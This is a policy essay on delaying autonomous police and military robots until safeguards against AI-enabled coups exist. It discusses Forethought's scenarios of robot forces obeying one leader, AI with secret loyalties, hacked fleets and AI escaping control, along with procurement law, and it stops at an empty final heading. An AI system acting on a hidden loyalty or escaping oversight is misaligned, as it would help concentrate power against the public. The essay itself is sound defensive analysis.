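# Slowing the deployment of police and military robots to gain time for safeguards

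## Why some people want police and military robots delayed

Police forces and armies already use robots, mostly small drones and wheeled machines that a person steers from a distance. The proposal to slow deployment is about autonomous coercive systems, future robots that could restrain, injure or kill people without an operator directing each action. To use force, governments have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and guards, and these human enforcers sometimes refuse.

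Supporters of delay want to keep that dependence in place for a while, at least inside a country's own borders, so that lawmakers and engineers can work out how to prevent one person from controlling a robot force. Waiting sacrifices some public safety and military strength, and a leader determined to seize power might deploy the robots anyway.

### Refusal as a check on power

The worry predates current AI. In a 2012 piece for Human Rights Watch, its Washington director, Tom Malinowski, listed men who lost power or failed to take it because troops would not fire on their own people: the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. He asked readers to imagine Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones that hunt protest leaders or fire on any gathering of more than five people.

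Malinowski picked cases in which refusal worked. Many armies have fired on crowds, and he conceded that human soldiers can commit terrible crimes on command, so refusal is an unreliable check. But the argument holds as long as soldiers refuse often enough that rulers have to take the possibility into account.

Human police and soldiers may restrain a ruler even when none of them refuses orders. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, starts from a political science theory that leaders stay in power by providing benefits to a winning coalition. A leader who can repress people cheaply, without a large police force or militia, has less reason to provide those benefits. On this view, human enforcers restrain a ruler partly because keeping them content is expensive.

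Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, told the UN Human Rights Council that states could use autonomous weapons domestically, against demonstrators. Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. He also repeated a remark that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. However, an army that cannot mutiny would also give some protection to an elected government with unruly generals.

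### Forethought's argument about coups

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The part about soldiers and robots runs roughly like this:

1. Using force on a large scale takes many people, so even a dictator depends on others.
2. The reluctance of those people to carry out illegal or unethical orders has checked rulers throughout history.
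3. Sufficiently advanced AI could control robots and drones that fully replace soldiers.
4. Whoever shapes the command structure could make those systems obey one person or a small group.
5. That person could then take power, or keep it, without any human support.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up published more than a year later, gives a recent example for the second step. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something much worse.

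The third step depends on AI that beats top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and the other skills useful for seizing power, and that can also do physical work through robots. In April 2025, Forethought described such systems as far beyond anything then available, though plausible within five or ten years.

Forethought offers a scenario for the fourth step, which sceptics are most likely to doubt because no democracy would knowingly buy a private army for its president. In the scenario, nobody plans a coup. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the military buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

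It is hard to design a robot force that resists coups. Military AI at the time of the report only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for legality. A coup-resistant force would have to refuse some orders even when a commander insisted they were lawful. Officers may not want such a weapon, and it is unclear what it should do in a good-faith constitutional dispute.

Even a modest robot force might be enough for a coup, so the argument does not depend on a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and some with far fewer people. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

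This inference is weaker than it looks. Those small forces won because everyone else stood aside, out of confusion, fear of bloodshed, or a belief that the coup had support. Forethought itself observes that coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Sixty robots in Washington or Paris would face a large human army with good reason to resist. Still, the danger would begin some way before robots replaced every soldier, and nobody has a good estimate of how far before.

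Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. The systems may have a command structure that favours one person. They may have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built the AI. An attacker may hack them. Or someone may use advanced AI to design and build a new force in secret. The first three require the state to have deployed such systems, so slowing deployment would block them for a time. It would do little about the fourth, and nothing about more familiar ways of taking power, in which AI helps with surveillance, propaganda or legal manoeuvre but the soldiers and police are still human.

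### From safeguards to delay

Forethought mainly recommends three safeguards, rather than delay, for governments that deploy AI in their armed forces. The systems should follow the law, so that an order to stage a coup fails. Command should be distributed, so that no single person directs enough systems to seize power. And the military should buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty or faulty code in one company's systems does not affect the whole force. To support these safeguards, Forethought also recommends audits for secret loyalties, strong information security inside AI companies, and more oversight by legislatures. It admits that a powerful leader could remove some of these protections, though it expects well-built ones to be harder to remove.

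Forethought wants the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, but several of them could take years to develop. Someone has to specify what a robot that obeys the law should do in thousands of difficult cases, then test whether it does so. Auditors have to find loyalties that a very capable developer may have hidden.

Delaying deployment is a further proposal that builds on these measures. It aims to lengthen the safeguard window, which is the time between AI becoming able to run autonomous coercive systems and the deployment of enough of them to replace human enforcers. Police and defence ministries have little control over when the window opens, because that depends on progress in AI. But governments can keep it open longer by buying and deploying the systems later, which leaves more time to put the other measures in place. If nobody uses that time, the delay only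 postpones the danger.

Very few people have argued in print for this kind of delay. Heyns came closest in 2013, when he asked every state to declare a national moratorium on producing, acquiring, deploying and using lethal autonomous robots until an international framework existed, as reported in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. But he was concerned mostly with the laws of war and with who answers for a wrongful death, and domestic repression was only a small part of his case. No prominent author appears to have proposed slowing the domestic deployment of robots specifically to gain time for safeguards.

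What exists is a set of neighbours:

- Malinowski wanted a treaty banning offensive weapons that can kill without human intervention.
- ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US advocacy group, asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.
- Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and wants cities and states to stop buying armed robots altogether.
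- The AI company Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, a dispute covered in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

Each of these might slow deployment in practice, but none is a plan to delay it until a particular condition is met. Forethought, the group that did most to describe the danger, counts slower adoption as a serious downside in its follow-up, because "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". It prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Its suggestions include a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command, a requirement that several people authorise an action, and geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside a set area. Anyone defending delay has to explain why measures like these will not be ready without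 it.

### Which robots the argument concerns

The term "police robot" covers bomb-disposal machines, camera drones and, in principle, riot squads made up of robots. Three distinctions show which of these could replace human enforcers.

**Remote-controlled or autonomous.** Autonomy comes in degrees. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 survey by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, starts with machines that an operator steers throughout, perhaps with help in avoiding collisions. Further along, an operator sends the robot to a location, watches, and overrides it if necessary. At the far end, the operator sets a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, and leaves the robot to carry it out. One robot can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, so a buyer learns little from the word "autonomous" on a sales brochure. For the refusal argument, the task that matters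 is the use of force. A drone that flies itself to an address still counts here as remote-controlled if a human operator must order every use of force.

A remotely controlled robot still has a human operator who can refuse to use force, but operating from a distance may make refusal less likely. Guariglia told 404 Media, for *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, that pressing a button would be far less of an emotional and physical burden than confronting someone face to face. If one operator can do the work of ten officers, there are also nine fewer people who could refuse.

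An unarmed robot can find a protester, but a person still has to make the arrest. For this purpose, "armed" should include robots with Tasers, pepper spray or devices that tie people up, since a government can clear a square with these without killing anyone. Many unarmed robots are also easy to arm, because a weapon is just another attachment.

**Domestic or foreign use.** The refusal argument concerns force against a government's own population. It applies much less to robots on a foreign battlefield, where the reasons for and against are different. But the same robot can be used in either place, depending on its orders. Unless something prevents it, robots that an army buys to deter an invasion can be deployed in the capital. Heyns noted how easily armed drones had moved beyond recognised battlefields, and EFF has made the same point about wartime tools coming into use at home.

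### What police have in 2026

In the best-known US case of a police robot killing someone, Dallas officers in 2016 attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill an active shooter after negotiations broke down. Humans made every decision, so the case offers little evidence about autonomous robots, but it shows how quickly police can turn an unarmed robot into a weapon. That same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect, and nobody was killed.

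Most police robots do routine work. Isaacs and colleagues found four-legged "robot dogs", such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, in the New York and Los Angeles police departments. They also found wheeled robots that patrol set areas without supervision. Police abroad have gone further and used robots that carry pepper spray, tear gas or paintballs.

Drones have spread fastest. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began launching camera drones from the roof of their headquarters to respond to emergency calls, and by 2023 the drones had responded to more than 16,000. Such programs are called "drone as first responder". Los Angeles had been running a pilot program for nearly a year by July 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD chief describes how police have been using drones as first responders* (2026). Orlando police deployed drones more than 900 times between October and June, according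 to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). EFF sees the rush of departments seeking new federal waivers as a shift from drones piloted by humans to autonomous ones that run on AI.

These drones carry cameras. No US police department is known to use a robot that decides for itself to apply force, and federal aviation rules prohibit flying a drone with a dangerous weapon on board. Companies are nonetheless working on armed models:

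- Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone in 2022 as an answer to mass shootings and paused it after a public backlash. It later bought a firm whose drone can let off five blasts of 165 decibels, louder than a handgun.
- Wrap Technologies has tested a drone attachment that fires its BolaWrap restraint at a person, in a controlled trial in Austin, Texas, described in HSToday's *Wrap and Mithril Defense Showcase Drone-to-Human Interdiction Testing*. Promotional copy in Pine Knot News' *Wrap Technologies* (2026) still listed the drone version as under development that summer.
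- Campus Guardian Angel planned pilots for autumn 2026 in schools in Georgia and Florida, with drones that swarm, ram or spray irritants at a gunman. Guariglia objects that the demonstrations so far involve stationary mannequins.

Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its machines. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming them. Bry was talking about the military, but Guariglia worries that company policy has also been setting many of the limits on police that law should set.

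New Orleans, a Skydio customer, shows how little protection a police department's own rules can offer. Its 2024 drone manual banned weapons. A revision dated 21 June 2026, which 404 Media obtained, allowed them with the police superintendent's written approval. Three days later, the city council voted 4 to 3 to pay for more drones. A police captain had told the council in April that none were armed. A local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members. By 1 July the department had restored the ban and said the revision had only been a draft.

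## Choosing what to slow and estimating the time gained

The New Orleans policy dealt only with weapons on drones. A delay could instead target autonomy in using force, the number of robots an agency has, general-purpose designs, or the software that runs the machines. Some of these rules would cause little disruption but be easy to undo. Others would be harder to undo but would also hold back robots that stack shelves or look after the elderly.

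### Weapons, autonomy and numbers

A ban on arming robots is easy to write and would still allow most useful robots, such as police camera drones. But weapons are easy to add later, and a humanoid robot with good hands could pick up a rifle made for people. The ban would therefore delay only the last and quickest step in deploying armed robots.

Limiting autonomy in the use of force fits the refusal argument better, since a person who has to order each shot can refuse. But compliance would be hard to check. Whether a robot waits for an order depends on its software, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at the machine, and an update could change its behavior overnight. The rule would also have to limit how many robots one operator may command, since otherwise a single loyal officer could approve the shots of a hundred machines.

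A cap on the number of armed robots would address the danger most directly, because a mayor would still need police officers with ten robots but might not with ten thousand. It would also let agencies test robots and keep a few for hostage rescues. However, nobody knows where to set the cap, because some coups have needed few soldiers, and agencies could get around it by lending each other robots.

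Robots are hard to count. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market researcher IDC put the world total at nearly 25,000. Analysts disagree this much about a product that companies advertise, so a cap would have to rest on agency inventories that auditors can inspect.

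### General-purpose robots and their software

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US policy research organisation RAND, makes the main case for restricting general-purpose robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that robots with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can), high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power could create a "systemic vulnerability". An attacker who found a flaw common to many of these robots could take over all of them at once.

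One example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while hijacked vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping.

The RAND paper covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, foreign states and AI that has escaped human control, but not by a country's own leader. A leader would have an easier time than any of those attackers, because a government can order an update to its own robots without hacking anything.

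Vermeer and colleagues prefer specialised robots to general ones. They borrow a principle from computer security, that a system should have only the functions its job requires. A designer would leave out any arms, sensors, speed and computing power the task does not need, and would have to justify each addition. This limits the harm from hacking, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. A police force following this principle would buy one robot for inspecting bombs and another for searching collapsed buildings, and neither would be much use for clearing a crowd from a square. Specialised robots can still do harm, as in 2016, when Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

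The paper finds few, if any, ways to restrict dangerous robot abilities across the board without economic loss, because most of the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. It therefore proposes outright bans only in extreme cases. It would ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for all civilian purposes, and keep robots of any kind out of places like military command centres and the Oval Office.

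They would still let the armed forces have such robots, and a coup would be most likely to start in an army. But most of the economic loss they describe comes from restricting robots in homes, in warehouses and on roads. A rule confined to police and soldiers would avoid much of that loss, though it would have other drawbacks.

For software, the paper suggests keeping AGI out of the programs that control robots and using narrower AI made for navigation and particular tasks. AGI would need a human's approval to write or download a control program. Robots would accept updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. The charging-station rule would prevent a hacker from changing a whole fleet by radio, but it would do less against a government that owns the stations.

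Whether a software rule would gain much time depends on what is limiting robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids' "brains", more than their bodies, keep them from being very useful yet. If that is right, software is the best thing to restrict. But a software restriction is also the easiest to undo, because once a good enough program exists, anyone who has it can copy it to every compatible robot already built.

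### The latest of three dates

Robots can replace human enforcers only when AI can run them well enough, factories have made enough of them, and the law lets agencies use them. Call these dates T for technical readiness, M for mass production and L for legal permission. Replacement becomes possible at the latest of the three:

D = max(T, M, L)

In the simplest case, a ban changes only L. Its effective delay, meaning how much later robots can replace human enforcers, is the time from the later of T and M to the end of the ban. If the ban ends before the later of T and M, the effective delay is zero.

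Suppose AI is ready in 2032, factories have made enough robots by 2034, and a ban starts in 2027. The dates are invented.

| Ban ends | Nominal delay | Replacement possible | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | none | 2034 | none |
| 2033 | 6 years | 2034 | none |
| 2036 | 9 years | 2036 | 2 years |

The nominal delay is the length of time written into the rule. Extending the ban from six years to nine adds three years of nominal delay but only two years of effective delay, because factories would not be ready to supply the robots until the end of the seventh year anyway.

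The actual dates are uncertain, which makes short bans look a little better. If readiness stays at 2032 but mass production is equally likely to arrive in 2031, 2034 or 2037, a ban until 2033 gains one year in the early case and nothing in the others, an average of four months. A ban until 2036 gains four years, two years or nothing, an average of two years. Most of the gain comes if robots arrive early, when safeguards are likely to be least ready.

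### How soon robots could be ready and plentiful

Company announcements are a poor guide to technical readiness. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that Foundation, a San Francisco company, had signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. Two months later, *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (Focal News, 2026) reported that federal records and experts contradicted the company's claims about its contracts and its use of robots on the battlefield.

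Forecasts for civilian robots are more useful, but only indirectly. The question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 74% for a robot that learns new tasks from video and sells for under $20,000, though such a robot might still be useless in a riot.

The evidence on mass production is better. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16 million drones. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Growth has continued so far. Chen (2026) reports in *China's robot rush* that in June 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for that year's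 shipments in China to 50,000.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027 because robots could do most manual work. Manufacturers would first need more factories. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world supply would cover only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

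| Robot | Output in 2025 | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Higher rate, still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

These are world totals, and most of the robots would go to civilian buyers. But police and armies would still get 150,000 humanoids a year if they took a tenth of the lowest estimate. The estimates also assume that human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Factories might grow faster with very capable AI in charge.

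The type of robot therefore matters when choosing what to slow. Production of humanoids could lag behind the software by several years, and a ban that ended before production caught up would gain nothing. Drones are already plentiful, so if AI could run armed drones by 2032, a ban to 2033 would gain a year and a ban to 2036 would gain four. Drones alone could not fully replace police, because they cannot handcuff anyone or guard a prison, but they could frighten a crowd off the streets.

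The law can also push back the production date, because few companies will build a factory for a robot that nobody is allowed to buy. Suppose the robots in the first example had no civilian market, and manufacturers waited until 2036 to start building factories that take two years to complete. Replacement would then become possible no earlier than 2038, and the ban would have gained at least four years. A ban can delay production of specialised riot-control robots in this way, but not of drones, robot dogs or humanoids, because companies will keep making those for other customers.

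### The stockpile effect

Robots that companies build during a ban can go into service all at once when it ends. This is the stockpile effect. People who debate pausing AI development have a similar worry about computing power that piles up during a pause.

Suppose that the dates in the first example fall at the end of each year, that factories make 10,000 suitable robots in 2032 and double their output every year, and that 60,000 robots are enough to replace a country's human enforcers. If there is no ban and agencies buy every robot, they have 30,000 by the end of 2033 and 70,000 by the end of 2034. If the law forbids use until the end of 2036, agencies have none in service until then, but factories have made 310,000 by that date, more than five times the number needed.

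The ban has still gained two years, but the country has lost the gradual build-up. Without the ban, a partial robot force would have spent nearly two years making mistakes in public, while judges heard the first cases and legislators could still stop buying. Instead, a government could go from no robots to more than enough in the time it takes to install the software and train some supervisors, and every flaw would show up at full scale.

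If the law bans only the use of these robots, the police can stockpile them and wait. If it also bans buying them, the robots will belong to factories, shops and farms, and a government would have to buy or seize them first, which takes time and is hard to hide.

A limit on yearly purchases after the ban would restore much of the gradual build-up. At 20,000 robots a year, agencies would need three more years to reach 60,000. The limit works best when agencies do not already own the robots, because a leader with a stockpile might ignore it.

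### Six weeks that gained a few days

A recent case from AI development shows that a pause's effective delay can be much shorter than its nominal length. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to allow time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's forecasting model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

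The gap is so large because Anthropic stopped one training run and carried on with other research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei nonetheless calls six weeks "very substantial", since US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because Amodei was talking about Anthropic's place in a race, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. A robot ban could be just as lopsided, with police going without robots for the whole nominal delay and the public gaining only the effective part.

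A short delay that applies repeatedly can gain more time than a longer one that applies once. Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

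These ratios should not be applied to robots. Delays at each step of AI development can add up because new models help to build their successors, but police drones do not help to design new drones. A rule on robots can still fail for the same reason as the six-week pause. If police may not use autonomous robots while the army develops them and manufacturers test them abroad, the technology will be ready on the original date. Reviewing every new model and major software update might delay deployment longer than a single moratorium, provided the reviewers can refuse approval.

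### What extra time is worth

A delay is useful if safeguards arrive during it that would otherwise have come too late. One simple way to estimate this is to assume that lawmakers and engineers put adequate safeguards in place at a constant rate of 5% a year for as long as the safeguard window stays open. If the window lasts W years, the chance that they succeed before it closes is:

P = 1 − exp(−0.05W)

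This gives a 22% chance for a window of five years, 26% for six and 33% for eight. In the example with a ban to 2036, the window grows from two years to four, which raises the chance from about 10% to 18%. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the rate, and the formula ignores anything people achieve before the window opens.

The value of extra time depends heavily on the rate. Here is what three more years would add to a five-year window:

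| Yearly rate | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 8 years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 5% | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| 20% | 63% | 80% | 17 |
| 50% | 92% | 98% | 6 |

Delay helps most when progress on safeguards is steady but not fast. If safeguards are nearly finished, they will probably be ready anyway, and if hardly anyone is working on them, three more years will not change much. Supporters of delay therefore weaken their case when they say that safeguards are hopelessly far off.

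### Whether people would use the time

The formula assumes that people keep working on safeguards at the same rate however long the delay lasts. Talks on autonomous weapons give reason to doubt this. Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* reports that governments at the UN have debated a treaty for more than a decade. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the military powers that refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI. It also quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz on the growing gap between these talks and armies' adoption of AI.

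A decade of talks without a treaty is a reason to doubt the higher rates in the table, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 5% a year from zero. The chance of getting no treaty in ten years would be 61% at 5% a year and 14% at 20%. The comparison is also imperfect, because a treaty needs the consent of rivals, while a country can adopt safeguards for its own police without that consent.

A delay could slow the work on safeguards. Legislators who have just banned police robots may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and researchers may find it harder to raise money for tests on machines that nobody is allowed to use. If extending the window from five years to eight reduced the annual chance of success from 5% to about 3%, the overall chance would be no higher than before.

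Time before deployment may also be worth more than time after it. Vermeer and colleagues argue that designs and standards are still fairly easy to change, but will get harder to change as robots spread and people build habits around them. Once a police force has trained its staff on one company's robots, a new rule about who can give the robots orders means retraining the staff and perhaps replacing the fleet.

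In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) included the same condition in the case for slower AI development: "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A robot law could make this condition binding by naming the safeguards, paying for the laboratory that tests them, and requiring an annual public report on which tests the robots still fail. If two or three reports in a row showed no progress, legislators would have good reason to doubt that a longer delay would help.

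### Taking power without robots

Slowing the deployment of robots would leave other ways to seize or keep power. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (February 2026) condemned both AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance doesn't require robots, and it could also weaken the check that a delay is meant to protect, which is that soldiers and police can refuse orders. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order if they expect others to refuse too. A ruler whose AI reads their messages could identify the doubters and transfer them before giving the order, leaving fewer human enforcers who would refuse.

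Loyal AI in government offices is another route. Rulers depend on civil servants as well as soldiers, to collect taxes, issue licences and prepare prosecutions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritise presidential orders, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. The president can then censor, spread propaganda and pursue opponents with far less help from human officials. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

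Office software needs no factory, so M hardly matters for it. An agency could install it as soon as it worked and was legal, possibly years before anyone had built enough robots to replace the police. Forethought adds that a small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan political strategy and find weak points in the constitution, without putting any AI into government.

A leader who took this path would still need people to make arrests and guard prisons, so delaying robots would keep some of its value. But refusal works best against a plainly illegal order, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. If a president has already gradually won over the courts and the legislature, an officer may receive a valid warrant to arrest an opposition leader and see no reason to refuse.

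## Limiting what agencies may buy

A procurement limit restricts what a public agency may buy or requires it to get approval before buying. It keeps police from stockpiling robots, which a law against use alone does not. Its drafters have to decide who gives approval, what the agency must disclose, what happens to equipment it already owns and when approval expires. A 2021 California law covers all four points, and a year later San Francisco and Oakland had to apply it to armed robots.

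### California's military equipment law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021) bars local police, sheriffs, district attorneys and county probation departments from acquiring "military equipment" until their governing body, usually a city council or county board of supervisors, has passed an ordinance approving a policy for its use.

"Military equipment" under Assembly Bill 481 includes unmanned, remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, armed or not, and weaponised vehicles of any kind. A department has some basis for arguing that an ordinary commercial robot is exempt, because the law excludes general equipment that the federal Defense Logistics Agency neither prohibits nor controls. A later bill in the California Legislature (2023) would have removed unarmed drones and robots from the law, but the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly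 Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) still lists them.

A department must post its proposed policy online at least 30 days before any hearing. The policy has to describe what each type of equipment can do, how many the department wants, what they cost, what officers may do with them and who will check that officers comply. The governing body may approve it only after finding that:

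- no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe;
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and civil rights;
- any purchase is reasonably cost-effective;
- the department followed its earlier policies, or has corrected any breaches.

Departments that already owned such equipment had until 1 May 2022 to begin seeking approval. If the governing body did not approve the policy within 180 days of receiving it, the department had to stop using the equipment until it got approval. A council that wanted delay could therefore suspend a robot's use by not acting.

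The default for renewals is weaker. Each year the department reports on uses, complaints, violations, costs and quantities, and the governing body votes on whether to renew approval. But the law sets no date on which approval ends if the vote never happens. A law meant to delay robot deployment should make approval lapse unless the governing body renews it.

State agencies are exempt from most of these requirements. They have to write a policy, publish it and send it to the governor, but they do not need anyone's approval. The law also sets no penalty of its own for a department that buys without seeking approval.

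### San Francisco and Oakland

*San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reported that the new law prompted San Francisco's vote on lethal robots, and that San Francisco and Oakland were the only California cities where police had so far publicly discussed robots as part of the approval process.

Oakland's police asked for authority to use robots armed with shotguns in some circumstances, but gave up in October 2022 because of public anger, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024).

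San Francisco's police went further with a draft policy that allowed remote-controlled robots to kill when the risk to life was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available", as quoted in Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). An assistant chief gave the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when officers might need one. The department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots, but that officers could attach explosive charges to them, according to ABC 17 News.

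On 29 November, the supervisors tightened the wording. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and only three named senior officers could authorise a killing. The supervisors then approved the policy, and reversed themselves a week later. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) records the votes:

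| Date in 2022 | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Approve the policy, with lethal robots allowed | 8 | 3 |
| 6 December | Replace that permission with a ban | 8 | 3 |
| 6 December | Approve the policy, with the ban | 11 | 0 |
| 13 December | Pass the ordinance | 10 | 1 |

The new sentence was "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." On 6 December, five supervisors who had backed the policy on 29 November voted for the ban.

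The permission to kill with robots never took effect, because the ordinance still needed a second vote. In the week between the two votes, more than 100 people protested at City Hall. *From SF Supervisor Dean Preston* (Preston, 2022), a press release from one of the three original opponents, also mentions doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency rules. A city that required only one vote would have authorized lethal robots before most residents heard about them.

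The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in 2026, still contains the same ban. It also lists 17 ground robots, five of them broken, none of which the ordinance took away. The department also keeps two "disrupters", steel tubes that a robot can carry and that use a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspicious package. So the city has restricted how officers may use robots without reducing what the robots are able to do, and a future board could lift the ban by ordinary votes.

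The ban is also narrow. It appears in the policy's section on ground robots, while drones came later under a separate ordinance, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It prohibits only deadly force, so a robot that sprayed tear gas would not break the ban, though it would need the board's approval.

Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, argued in The Hill (*How ‘killer robots’ can help us learn from mistakes*) that both cities moved too fast and consulted too few people. Preston also complained that the public had too little time (Fortune, 2022). But the San Francisco Police Department (2023) counted 11 public hearings between May and December in a presentation. Perhaps people overlooked the robots because they were in a long list that also included armoured vehicles and stun grenades. The supervisors made all four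 required findings for the entire inventory in one sentence. A separate vote on each type of robot would be harder to overlook.

Depp's other criticism, which matters more for delaying deployment, is that the police already owned the robots. They argued that they would have to get rid of the robots if the supervisors withheld approval, which made refusal look wasteful. Depp wants agencies to get authorisation before buying, as California's law now requires for new equipment.

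Approval took about seven months in San Francisco. If councils usually say yes, a law like California's will only delay each purchase by months. A delay of years would require a stricter rule, such as one that forbids councils to approve autonomous coercive systems until the systems pass specified tests. California's law also requires annual reports on quantities, which are the kind of inventory that a cap on robot numbers would need.

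### The Policing Project's model rules

A council that approves a robot still has to set terms for its use. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted ten rules on accountability for this purpose.

Lawmakers, rather than police departments, would list the permitted uses of robots and limit the data robots collect. Departments would report every deployment and normally announce in advance where patrol robots will go and why. Human operators would decide where a robot goes and how it deals with people, and the system would log their commands automatically. Only an identified human could talk to people through a robot. An outside official, such as the state attorney general, would carry out audits, and independent testers would check safety. To enforce these rules, the law could let people sue for harm or give an independent body power to act.

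The command log is the most valuable of these for keeping human enforcers in charge. It could record who ordered each use of force and how many robots that person was controlling. But the log would have to come from software that the department and its supplier cannot secretly alter.

The Policing Project also wants vendors to be able to disable robots, or particular features, when an agency breaks the law or the terms of sale. This would let a company stop an illegal deployment, but it would also let the company, or anyone who hacked it, turn off a city's police robots. A safer design might require a court order and let the vendor stop a robot but not steer it.

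None of the ten rules caps the number of robots. A department could follow all of them and still replace many of its officers with robots, as long as the remaining officers gave the orders.

### Ways around a purchase limit

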